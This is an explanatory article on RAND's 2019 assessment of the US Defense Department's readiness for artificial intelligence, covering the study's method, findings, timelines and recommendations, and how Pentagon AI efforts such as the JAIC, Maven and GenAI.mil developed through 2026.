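# RAND's 2019 assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for artificial intelligence

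## Why the study was commissioned and how it was done

*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, assesses how ready the United States military was, at the end of the 2010s, to use artificial intelligence (AI) widely. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, published the study. The RAND unit that did the work is a federally funded research and development center, a private institute that the government pays over the long term for outside research. Danielle Tarraf, an information scientist, led the team of 24 authors. They judged that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) was poorly placed to use AI widely, and made 11 recommendations.

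The Pentagon uses "posture" to mean how well placed an organization is to build or buy a technology, test it, field it and keep it working. RAND asked about AI "at scale", which meant going beyond demonstrations, pilots and isolated uses to AI's full potential across the Pentagon. This demanding standard partly explains the study's severity, because a military could have several excellent AI programs and still fall well short.

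The Pentagon is also hard to assess as a single organization because the services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps) control most of their own budgets and purchases. Tarraf and colleagues thought it was fairer to compare the Pentagon to a conglomerate than to a company. On June 27, 2018, the deputy secretary of defense issued a memo setting up a central office for AI, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). According to *JAIC*, a note from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the idea dates to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research. The Pentagon's AI strategy made the center the focal point for carrying it out.

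Much of the excitement behind these moves came from deep learning, a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. Engineers feed examples to a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers of adjustable numbers. A training procedure compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can handle examples it wasn't trained on. In the form most common in 2019, people first had to label every example with the right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a truck. RAND warned that the military might not have enough of this labeled training data for the battlefield.

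### From Congress to RAND

Congress ordered the study in Section 238(e) of the defense authorization act for 2019, the annual military policy law, enacted on August 13, 2018. Section 238 required the secretary of defense to coordinate the Pentagon's AI work and put a senior official in charge of it. Under subsection (e), that official had one year to study AI's past, present and future, consult experts inside and outside government, and report to the congressional defense committees. Legislators wanted a review of the Pentagon's "competitiveness" in AI and recommendations on organization, talent, research investment, data standards and further legislation.

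"Competitiveness" referred to competition with other countries, which also figured in the politics of Section 238. At a U.S. House hearing, a member of the responsible committee presented the section as part of the answer to China's "whole-of-society approach" to AI. *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI*, an August 2018 commentary from the think tank CNAS, also counted competition with China among the concerns visible in the law.

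In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, asked RAND for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" Section 238(e). The phrase fit because Shanahan did not become the senior official described in the law until October 2019. RAND's team started on December 21, and on January 11, 2019, some of its members met the congressional staff who had drafted the provision.

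The staff changed the assignment's focus. They wanted the study to examine whether the Pentagon was set up to build and buy AI, rather than compare it with its main rivals, then China and Russia. They already had plenty of reports on AI technology and did not want another, though some "myth busting" might be in order. They also asked for a method that would work for other technologies later. The JAIC, the study's sponsor, also advised focusing on the Pentagon itself.

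The study grew partly out of worry about China, but it does not assess whether the Pentagon was ahead of China or behind it. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) explained in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary for policymakers, that such a comparison lay outside their mandate. The study therefore lets readers judge the Pentagon only against its own ambitions.

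The law required the report by August 13, 2019. After a request from the Pentagon, the deadline moved to November 26, which left the team about nine months of effective working time.

### A question without a definition

RAND asked how well placed the Pentagon was to build or acquire, test, put into use and sustain, at scale, the technologies "falling under the broad AI umbrella". It deliberately left that term vague. The Congressional Research Service had noted in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (January 2019) that the US government had no official definition of AI. Section 238 contained a five-part definition for the law's own purposes, but it also ordered the secretary of defense to write another by August.

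Tarraf and colleagues declined to add a definition of AI, and argued that each obvious approach fails. A definition based on aspiration, such as "machines that think", is easy to write, but it feeds hype and doesn't help decide which projects count as AI. A definition based on technique fails because the techniques that people call AI keep changing. A list of capabilities, such as recognizing objects in pictures, is hard to keep current because the field moves so quickly. When the team asked 21 interviewees whether the Pentagon would benefit from a single definition, 11 were in favor, 6 were against and 4 had mixed feelings. Supporters hoped it would help track money and talent, while doubters expected the services to interpret any wording in their own way.

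Leaving the term "artificial intelligence" open suited the interviews, since people could talk about whatever they were building, but it works much less well for counting. The authors conceded that the Pentagon needed some agreed boundary around AI to add up its spending or find its specialists, but they doubted that a single definition would provide one and did not resolve the problem.

In place of a definition they had a framework of six dimensions.

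| Dimension | What RAND looked at |
|---|---|
| Organization | Vision, strategy and money committed; who holds which mandate and powers |
| Advancement | Research, prototypes and testing |
| Adoption | Buying, fielding and maintaining AI; rewriting doctrine and procedures to use it |
| Innovation | Internal culture; ways to bring in outside ideas and people |
| Data | Data as a resource; rules for collecting and using it; storage and computing |
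| Talent | Skills needed; recruitment, retention and careers |

Five of the six dimensions would apply to almost any technology, as the congressional staff had asked; only the data dimension is specific to AI. RAND combined advancement and adoption when presenting its findings because AI development is a cycle rather than a sequence from research to purchase to maintenance. Developers train a system, field it, see how it performs and train it again, in some cases every few hours.

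### Interviews, histories and a closed annex

The study relied mainly on 102 interviews: 59 in the Pentagon, 9 elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and 9 in universities. Each lasted about an hour and loosely followed prepared questions. The interviewers took notes but, to encourage frankness, made no recordings. They promised to list only organizations, not individuals. The government interviews began on either February 27 or April 3, 2019 (the published text gives both dates), and ended on August 29. The team started interviewing companies and universities later so that it could ask about problems it had already heard of at the Pentagon.

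The industry interviews covered 16 organizations: five technology firms, four defense contractors, three investment banks, two consultancies and two hospitals. RAND chose banks because their uses of AI vary about as widely as the Pentagon's. Hospitals, like the Pentagon, run a mix of computer systems from many contractors, and some had begun to bring AI researchers together with the doctors who would use the results.

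The sample had important gaps. RAND did not interview the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories, university-affiliated research centers or other federally funded research centers. RAND acknowledged that its choice of interviewees depended partly on access, especially in industry, where it would have liked to interview more widely. Google is not on the list, although the study's examples of recent progress include game-playing programs from DeepMind, which had the same parent company. Of the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run military operations, only Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, is listed. The sample represents the people who buy, research and administer technology much better than those who would use it in combat.

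Alongside the interviews, the team wrote six historical case studies:

- the Pentagon's earlier ventures into AI
- its record in software development
- its organization for cyber operations
- the "offset strategy" of the 1970s, which used superior electronics to make up for Soviet numbers
- the spread of drones after 2001
- Big Safari, an Air Force office that adapts existing aircraft quickly

RAND colleagues suggested histories to study, and the team chose six that it could finish in time and that together touched on every dimension. The team drew lessons from each history separately and did not compare them.

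One of RAND's main demands was that the Pentagon's AI strategy have baselines and metrics (a measured starting point and measures of progress from it). An earlier program on computer understanding of speech is good evidence for this. The Pentagon put $3 million into the five-year program in 1971. When researchers demonstrated three finished systems in 1976, they and the program's administrators could not agree on whether the systems had met the goals, because nobody had fully specified the test at the start. The drone history supports the demand more weakly. RAND inferred that clear numerical goals had probably helped a Pentagon task force expand drone patrols from 33 to 65, but the war going on at the time could also have driven the expansion, and a single case is not enough to separate the two causes.

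In the last part of the study, RAND reviewed how much money the Pentagon was putting into AI, over what time horizon and in what balance. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office provided program-level data from two budget cycles. This was the only quantitative part of the study, and its method and findings are both in an annex that the public cannot read.

### From notes to findings

To turn several hundred pages of interview notes into findings, the team used a program called Dedoose to attach codes, or topic labels, to passages. There were eight main codes: one for each of the six dimensions, one for what people took AI to mean, and one for action by Congress. The lead interviewer applied these. The person responsible for each dimension then went through all the interviews and added finer codes, such as separate ones for how the Pentagon and companies hire AI specialists. After that, team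 members wrote free-form memos on the themes they saw.

One person coded each dimension, which kept the labels consistent, and the authors said this was why they weren't worried about agreement between coders. It also left each person's reading unchecked by a second coder.

Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that much then depended on their own judgment. They treated all recurring themes as important, along with some rare ones. They rejected common opinions they thought were wrong, such as the belief that testing AI is the same as verifying ordinary software. They also had to decide which company practices would work at the Pentagon. They rarely reported how many people held a view, so readers often cannot tell how many people "some interviewees" refers to.

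According to the methods appendix, Pentagon interviewees often agreed about the obstacles but often disagreed about the solutions, sometimes within the same office. The study's account of the obstacles is therefore better supported than its recommendations, which rely more on industry practice and the researchers' own expertise.

### The sponsor's interest

The JAIC paid for the study, which recommended strengthening it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* raised this as "a word of caution", pointing out that Shanahan had hired RAND and that Congress had not dictated who should write the study. RAND also interviewed the JAIC, among other organizations, and showed it parts of the study's framework at interim progress reviews.

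However, RAND stated that the assessment was independent, congressional staff insisted that it should be, and the study was formally reviewed. The review was respectable quality control but hardly independent. The outside reviewer, Frank Kendall, had headed the Pentagon's central acquisition office under President Obama, so he offered knowledge of the department more than distance from it. Two of the three reviewers from inside RAND had also helped with the study.

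The report's content is better evidence of its independence. RAND criticized the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) for having no five-year plan and no objective precise enough to base one on. It also proposed an alternative to giving the JAIC power over the military services, and expected that the center would eventually make itself unnecessary if it succeeded.

If the sponsorship had an effect, it was probably on the study's premises. The Department of Defense had used wording from Section 238 to help frame the JAIC's roles, and RAND took those roles as given. Assuming that the JAIC must fulfill all of them makes it easier to conclude that it lacks the means. RAND also explicitly assumed that AI would transform the military and that the Pentagon should spread it widely instead of picking a few tools. Breaking Defense made a similar point, calling RAND highly respected but "not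 known for challenging the fundamental premises" of the Pentagon's questions.

The sponsor told RAND to leave out ethics because the Defense Innovation Board was already drafting ethical principles for AI, which the board approved on October 31, 2019. The study therefore examines whether military AI would work and be safe, but not which uses would be right.

### The verdict and its reception

RAND found the Pentagon's posture "significantly challenged across all dimensions", despite some positive signs. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) lacked the powers to do its job, nobody could yet show that AI was safe enough for critical systems, and data and specialists were hard to find. In the 2021 summary, Tarraf and colleagues more bluntly described the Pentagon as "poorly positioned".

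The public volume doesn't grade any dimension or set a threshold for being "challenged", which is a little awkward because the study faulted the Pentagon for lacking baselines and metrics. Later readers can check whether particular obstacles went away, but they have no original score to compare against.

The trade press read the study as a rebuke and made some errors in reporting it. Inside Defense stayed close to the text and led with the missing goals and metrics. RAND called the strategy far-reaching and objected that nobody could measure progress under it, so Defense News' *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?* went too far in reporting the conclusion as a "no". FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* called RAND an "independent auditor", which leaves out who was paying for the study. The $15 million that Breaking Defense took to be the study's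 only public figure for AI-specific activity was actually the yearly cost above which any single AI project had to be coordinated with the JAIC.

The Pentagon did not contest the findings. Its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, who was Shanahan's boss, called the study a "thorough and thoughtful critique" in a statement that MeriTalk carried. He also called getting AI into use across the military a "multi-generational task". RAND's estimates were more specific, ranging from under five years to more than ten.

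## When RAND expected military AI to be in wide use, and what happened

Those estimates depend on what the AI is for. Tarraf and colleagues compared two tasks that look alike to a user. One is recognizing cats in pictures from the web, on a computer in the Pentagon, with a ready-made set of labeled examples. The other is recognizing missile launchers in satellite images in real time during a battle. In 2019 engineers could already handle the cats, but perhaps not the launchers. Four factors account for the difference:

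- **control:** how far the military controls the environment in which people build and use the system
- **resources:** how much data, computing power and communications bandwidth is available
- **tempo:** how fast the system must produce an answer, from days down to real time
- **cost of failure:** how much harm an error does, and whether anyone can repair it

### Three kinds of military AI

RAND used these factors to sort military AI into three categories. Enterprise AI serves office and business functions, mission-support AI helps with military tasks away from combat, and operational AI works in combat, often inside a weapon.

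A system that manages service members' health records is an example of enterprise AI. It runs on computers that the Pentagon controls, data and storage are plentiful (or could be with more spending), and nobody needs an answer within seconds. RAND also expected that staff could fix errors without much lasting damage, though this is less true of a missing drug allergy than of a misfiled form.

Project Maven, which began in 2017, used machine learning to help analysts review the Pentagon's drone video. The drones filmed in war zones, where an enemy could hide things from them, but the processing took place in the United States, with good computers and connections. Analysts could check the software's suggestions before anyone acted on them, although missing a vehicle might still lead to deaths. RAND therefore counted Maven as mission-support AI.

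Skyborg was an Air Force project to develop software that could fly uncrewed jets alongside piloted fighters. All four factors make it operational AI. The software has to work in contested airspace, and if jamming cuts the radio link, it has only the computers on board. It has very little time to react, and a mistake could destroy the aircraft or kill the wrong people.

RAND drew the categories as overlapping circles with fuzzy edges. The four factors are independent in principle, but RAND thought they usually get harder together in practice, so it could arrange the categories along a single line.

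### The forecast and what it rested on

The authors offered their timelines as a "rough rule of thumb":

| Category | RAND's examples | Wide use expected | Counted from December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Finance, personnel and health-record systems | Within 5 years | By December 2024 |
| Mission-support AI | Project Maven, internet monitoring, logistics planning | In 5 to 10 years, for most uses | December 2024 to December 2029 |
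| Operational AI | Patriot, Aegis, Skyborg | After more than 10 years, for most uses | After December 2029 |

In its forecast, RAND assumed that the Pentagon would start investing enough in all three categories at once and keep paying for infrastructure and testing.

RAND divided the future into five-year blocks and matched one category to each, rather than calculating the dates. It chose five-year blocks for simplicity and because its industry interviews suggested that this was good planning practice. The interviews support the order of the categories much better than the number of years. In 15 of the government interviews, people with technical backgrounds put enterprise AI closest to deployment and operational AI furthest away. In three, they saw easy gains in all three categories. RAND did not report how many interviews supported the dates.

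One interviewee thought that combat AI might meet less red tape, because the Pentagon's bureaucracy accepts changes to warfighting more readily than changes to business processes. RAND also noted that offices have little reason to adopt money-saving software if they lose any money they don't spend. Two interviewees said senior military leaders had pressed them to work only on operational AI, and none of the researchers RAND met at the services' laboratories was working on enterprise AI. RAND's forecast instead followed the order of technical difficulty, which ran against much of what the Pentagon wanted to do.

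### Why combat uses looked far off

Enterprise AI seemed close to wide use because companies were already selling it, and a bank's personnel system has a lot in common with the Pentagon's. For the other two categories, RAND saw several obstacles in deep learning besides the difficulty of testing it.

Deep-learning systems were brittle. Researchers had shown that they could make a neural network misidentify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would barely notice. An enemy would have reason to exploit this. All eight interviewees whom RAND asked about such attacks considered them a serious problem without a clear technical solution.

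RAND also called the systems "artisanal" because engineers built each one for a particular job. A model that worked well on one task often failed on another, so a military with thousands of tasks would have to repeat much of the work for each one.

Finally, companies had designed the technology for their own needs. Commercial image classifiers needed retraining as their data changed. Their designers assumed that a connection to large remote computers would be available for retraining, but troops in combat may not have one.

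Companies and the military also wanted different things from the same model. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the real targets it finds. Suppose satellite images contain 100 hidden missile launchers. Model A flags 50 objects, all of them launchers, so its precision is 100% but its recall is only 50%. Model B flags 400 objects, 95 of them launchers, so its precision is about 24% and its recall is 95%.

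A web search engine should behave like Model A, since users look at a few results and don't care how many other good pages exist. Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, told Congress in December 2018 that commercial search favored precision. RAND argued that analysts hunting for launchers need high recall. Model B gives them 350 more objects to check but finds 45 more launchers, so it is the better choice if finding a launcher is worth more than about eight checks.

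This was probably the easiest to overcome of the obstacles RAND identified. Engineers can often raise recall, with some loss of precision, just by lowering the score at which a model flags an object. Achieving both high recall and high precision is much harder, especially if battlefield training data is scarce.

RAND also had a historical reason for caution. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the Strategic Computing Program to develop computers that could see, hear, talk, plan and reason. Critics in Congress and the Pentagon disliked open-ended research, so DARPA tied the work to specific projects for individual military services. The program greatly increased funding and trained more specialists, but its goals were far too ambitious, and researchers could not build some of the promised applications with the technology they had. RAND concluded that the Pentagon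 should not try to force progress by scheduling the delivery of immature technology.

RAND also concluded from this history that even experts struggle to predict which tasks will prove hard, so it qualified its own timelines. It expected some systems to arrive early, perhaps in electronic warfare, which is largely digital, or wherever a flawed tool would be better than none. It also warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to foresee and that future methods might not need such large data sets.

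### Enterprise AI came late, then spread fast

A rough measure of AI use comes from January 2025, almost exactly the end of RAND's first window. When the second Trump administration took office that month, about 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI, the kind that writes text or code on request. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave this figure at a conference. That was less than 3% of a workforce of about 3 million. Mazol described the tools of that time as "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other places.

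In December 2025, a year after the window closed, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models. It featured Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that 3 million people had access. According to Mazol, 1.7 million had used the platform by September 2026, and about 500,000 seemed to be using generative AI nearly every day.

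The official figures do not quite agree. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a claim of more than 2 million weekly users, which is impossible if only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform. The half million regular users, about one person in six, are a better measure of how far AI has entered daily work, because both larger figures can include people who tried it once.

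By this measure RAND was too optimistic by a year or more. But it leaves out much of what RAND meant by enterprise AI, since employees can use a chatbot to draft memos without changing how the Pentagon manages its finances or health records. Staff had also used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, but the number does not show how much useful work the agents do.

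RAND did not foresee the kind of AI that finally spread, the large language model. Developers train such a model mainly by having it predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. The text supplies the right answer, so people don't have to label each example. They rate and correct the model's answers later in training, but on a much smaller scale. The finished model can summarize a regulation, write code or draft a performance review without separate training for each job.

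For much office work, this removed two of the obstacles RAND had identified, the need for hand-labeled data and the need to build a new model for every task. There were early signs of this approach in 2019. OpenAI had released GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, that February, and the RAND study said in a footnote that reusing what a model had learned on one task might eventually reduce the custom work AI required. But the study mentioned advances in language mostly in connection with narrower jobs, such as translating text and sorting documents.

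RAND had also said that enterprise AI at scale would require the Pentagon to transform its culture to value and use its data, "a monumental endeavor". GenAI.mil reached more than half the workforce in about nine months without that transformation happening first. People can use a commercial chatbot before the Pentagon has cleaned up its databases, but AI that manages the Pentagon's own records still depends on those databases.

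One of RAND's interviewees came closer to what happened, predicting that machine learning would need less training data and that skilled people and computing power would matter more. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the spread of AI into everything scared him, mainly because of a shortage of computing power.

### Maven and the mission-support forecast

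Project Maven, RAND's main example of mission-support AI, has grown far beyond a pilot, with three years of RAND's window left. It led to the Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir, one of the technology companies RAND interviewed. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the system combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data to support combat operations.

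*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a new contract in May 2024 would extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands. By March 2026 every combatant command was using it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Starting October 1, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized staff at every level of the commands it listed.

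Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, reported that the Pentagon had also added $795 million to the contract's original $480 million, for work running to May 2029. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected a surge in demand. But the total of nearly $1.3 billion is a ceiling on what the Pentagon may order, and an undated record on the contract database HigherGov shows only about $329 million committed.

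On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the military to make Maven a program of record, a formal program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. In the memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, he promised "stable funding" and integration across the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called the deadline ambitious. The order is good evidence that the Pentagon intends to keep Maven, since many military prototypes never reach this stage.

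The system has also been used in war. Stanley said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He called this "using AI at scale". The figure shows heavy use, but it does not separate Maven's contribution from everything else that goes into a strike. It also does not measure precision (how many of the objects the software flagged were real targets) or recall (how many of the real targets it flagged).

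Progress in logistics, another of RAND's examples, is harder to judge. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data. Stanley, however, said that the Pentagon was good at tactical uses but not yet at connecting its supply chains back to procurement. RAND's forecast covered most mission-support AI, so Maven's success alone does not show that the forecast was right.

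Even so, this forecast fits events best, although the expected gap between the categories did not appear. Maven was spreading through the combatant commands in 2024 and 2025, before GenAI.mil existed. The interviewee who thought changes to warfighting would get through the bureaucracy more easily was talking about operational AI, but the remark fits Maven's early growth fairly well.

### Operational AI and the trouble with keeping score

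RAND expected most operational AI to take until at least December 2029 to come into wide use, so only wide use before then could prove the forecast wrong. Skyborg's work fed into the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing uncrewed jets to accompany piloted fighters. The program's two competing prototypes made their first test flights in August and October 2025, nearly six years after RAND's study, and were still far from wide use.

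In August 2023 the Pentagon tried to move faster by announcing Replicator, an effort to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had fielded hundreds, according to press reports, and a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later took over the work. The shortfall fits RAND's caution, and Replicator looks a little like the scheduled progress that RAND had warned against. But Replicator's numbers are a poor measure of AI, because its purchases included weapons such as the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone whose operator chooses the target.

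Maven is the strongest evidence that operational AI came early, if it counts as operational AI. TBS News' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* describes it as software that analyzes battlefield data and identifies targets. In the Iran campaign, Maven matched operational AI in its tempo and the consequences of its errors, but not in its resources, since in September 2026 Mazol was still seeking money from Congress for secure computing, including portable computing power for troops in the field. RAND had assumed that the four factors would usually get harder together, but in Maven's case they did not. Maven could be either mission-support AI that arrived on time or operational AI that arrived years early, depending on which factors get the most weight.

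The forecast is also hard to score for other reasons. RAND gave no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell a confident estimate from a guess. No one can measure AI's "full potential", RAND's standard for wide use. If wide use comes later than RAND forecast, the cause could be inadequate investment rather than a bad forecast, and RAND's review of AI spending is in the closed annex.

RAND's examples of operational AI include Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, and Aegis, which defends warships. Both entered service in the 1980s, so by RAND's classification the military had been using operational AI for decades before the study said that most of it was more than ten years away. The authors said, however, that their timelines concerned new systems and the recent advances in AI, chiefly deep learning. On that reading, Patriot and Aegis do not count, but a new air-defense system that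 used deep learning for only one of its functions might.

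## Who should run military AI

RAND assumed in its timelines that the Pentagon would invest enough in every kind of military AI at once, but in 2019 no single office could direct that investment. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) came closest. Tarraf and colleagues summarized its mission as spreading AI and its impact across the Pentagon, and found that it lacked the visibility, authority and long-term funding to do so.

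### A mission without the means

Other parts of the Pentagon had to coordinate AI projects above the $15 million threshold with the JAIC, but RAND could not tell how the center would enforce this. The JAIC could not order other parts of the Pentagon to act (directive authority) or control their spending (budget authority). If the Army and the Navy were each paying for the same software, the JAIC could list both projects, but it could not merge them or stop either one. RAND doubted that listing projects would do much to spread AI.

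Breaking Defense mistook that threshold for a spending figure and warned that the number left out AI inside larger programs. The number was far too low even for stand-alone work, since the JAIC alone had $89 million in fiscal 2019, according to *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

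RAND had no basis for judging whether the JAIC's budget was large enough. It worried more about how long the funding would last, because its industry interviews suggested that changes on this scale need large commitments over several years. It also could not establish whether the JAIC could make its own requests in the Pentagon's five-year budget plan. The JAIC's annual budget rose quickly, to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021, but the increase gave it no say over other organizations' budgets.

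The JAIC's visibility problem was that few people knew what it was for. Some interviewees pictured a library of good practice, and others a specialist center for a few jobs, such as setting testing standards. Others suggested it could be an agency reporting directly to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. RAND did not think better publicity would fix this, because the Pentagon had not decided what it wanted the center to be.

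The services also had AI organizations, and their powers were just as unclear. The Army's task force seemed to follow the JAIC's model. A captain, a fairly junior officer, co-led the Air Force's team. RAND took this as a sign that the Air Force was not seriously trying to centralize. RAND also listed a Navy task force but said in a footnote that it could not confirm the task force existed.

### Nothing to measure progress against

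The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy set out a vision, a lead organization and a list of activities, but no baselines or metrics. One of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's early projects, for example, used AI to predict when equipment would break down. A baseline might be the number of aircraft that unexpected faults ground each month, and a metric would be the change in that number. RAND wanted such measures to check progress and to keep leaders' support, since institutions take years to change and leaders will want to see results sooner.

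The services' strategies had the same gap. Only the Army's and the Air Force's were public. The Army concentrated on AI for combat, while the Air Force concentrated on the data and infrastructure that any AI would need.

Nobody could say how much the Pentagon was spending on AI, either. Its budgets did not separate out AI that was a small part of a larger system, and its offices did not agree on what counted as AI. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) describes one such disagreement. A technical manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory called a missile project AI, but the project's own manager said it was not, because the missiles used predefined flight formations.

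Published totals for Pentagon AI funding are hard to compare. The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI development in fiscal 2022, and GAO cautioned that this did not cover all its AI investments. For fiscal 2026, it requested $13.4 billion in its first dedicated budget line for autonomy and AI, MeriTalk reported. The later figure is about 15 times the earlier one, but it includes uncrewed aircraft, so the ratio is a poor measure of growth in AI spending itself.

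### Two ways to strengthen the center

RAND's first strategic recommendation, S-1, called on the Pentagon to match the powers and resources of its AI organizations to their mission of spreading AI. RAND used "strategic" for recommendations that involved a major effort or institutional shift. It offered two ways to carry out S-1 and did not choose between them.

Option 1 was to give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and workforce. A single office could then move money out of weak projects and end duplication. The Pentagon's actions would also match its talk of urgency and unity. The evidence for centralizing came mainly from industry. One interviewee said that central control at the start had been key to their organization's success, and that giving it up too early would probably have done harm.

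The main objection to Option 1 was the services' independence. A reform by Congress that took effect in February 2018 had broken up the Pentagon's central acquisition office and returned much of the power over purchasing to the services. Option 1 would have shifted power back toward the center, and RAND expected it to need Congress's support. The evidence from industry is also weaker than it looks, since a chief executive can give orders to every division of a company. RAND had itself compared the Pentagon to a conglomerate.

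Under Option 2, each service would keep control of its own AI work but run it through a central body with real powers inside that service. The JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service. If the council could not settle an issue, the director could take it to the deputy secretary, who could already give the services orders. Under either option, RAND wanted the director to be heard at the deputy secretary's main management meeting at least once a year.

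Option 2 was much easier to carry out because it needed no new law. But it gave the JAIC access to the deputy secretary rather than authority of its own, so its success would depend on the deputy secretary's interest in AI. RAND also described a more modest role for the center, in which it would set policy and standards and share expertise, but expected slower progress under that arrangement.

### Road maps, reviews and workshops

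Recommendations T-1 to T-4 covered what the central bodies should do with whatever powers they got. In T-1, RAND asked the JAIC for the first of several five-year road maps, with baselines and metrics. "Scaling AI" was too vague a goal to plan around, so RAND proposed that the JAIC begin by spreading enterprise AI while building the data and infrastructure needed for later uses. RAND admitted that this was less exciting than AI for combat, but thought it more likely to succeed. Yearly goals would provide early successes, and the metrics would cover people, infrastructure and the effects of AI as well as the technology. In T-2, RAND asked each service's AI body for a similar road map.

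T-3 was a proposed review, once or twice a year, of all the Pentagon's investments in AI. The JAIC would carry it out with the research and acquisition chiefs, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services, to find gaps and money that could be redirected. T-4 was a proposed workshop, at similar intervals, where the technical leaders of AI projects would discuss their work, including their failures.

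The reviews depended heavily on recommendation S-1, because without a way to get funding shifted they would produce only a better list of projects. They also required some agreement on which projects counted as AI, which RAND had not settled.

### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

Congress adopted neither option. In the defense act for fiscal 2021, it had the JAIC's director report directly to the deputy secretary for two years, rather than through the chief information officer. It also let the center sign its own contracts, with a limit of $75 million on new ones from funds for fiscal 2021 to 2025. Neither change gave the JAIC control over the military services. GAO found that by 2021 the center had moved from building AI itself to giving other offices technical help, advice and support with purchasing. That role was closer to RAND's modest fallback than to either of its options.

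In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which started work in February 2022 and replaced the JAIC. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the office's broader duties, which were to lead strategy and policy on data and AI, build shared infrastructure, and spread proven tools. The CDAO also supervised the Defense Digital Service, and the Pentagon's chief data officer was to work in line with the new office.

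The JAIC lasted about four years. RAND had expected the Pentagon to need a central AI body for ten years or more, until AI had spread so widely that the center could close. It had also expected the center's role to change over time. The JAIC's end in 2022 does not refute RAND's estimate, because a successor took over the same mission and added to it. The Pentagon still has a central AI office in December 2026.

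The CDAO has had less stability than RAND's five-year plans would have required. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering to put AI research, engineering and fielding under one official. Counting the JAIC, this was the office's third place in the hierarchy in seven years. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion", and Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought it signaled to the military that "This isn't a priority." But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helped the office work much more quickly.

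Both men had a stake in the answer. The history of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, gives Shanahan some support. Senior officials reportedly said that placing the unit under the research chief had "impeded its influence", and Congress later ordered it to report directly to the secretary.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the consolidation further in January 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, he made the research chief, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's single technology head. A new AI strategy dated January 9 from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, put the CDAO at the center of seven "pace-setting" projects.

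The office also got help obtaining data and getting past rules. Anyone who refuses it data now has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new board that can waive any requirement that slows AI down, unless the requirement is in law. These measures go well beyond what the JAIC had in 2019, but they cover data and rules, not the services' budgets and staff. Disputes also still go to someone higher up, much as in Option 2, and even the order to make the Maven Smart System a permanent program came from Feinberg.

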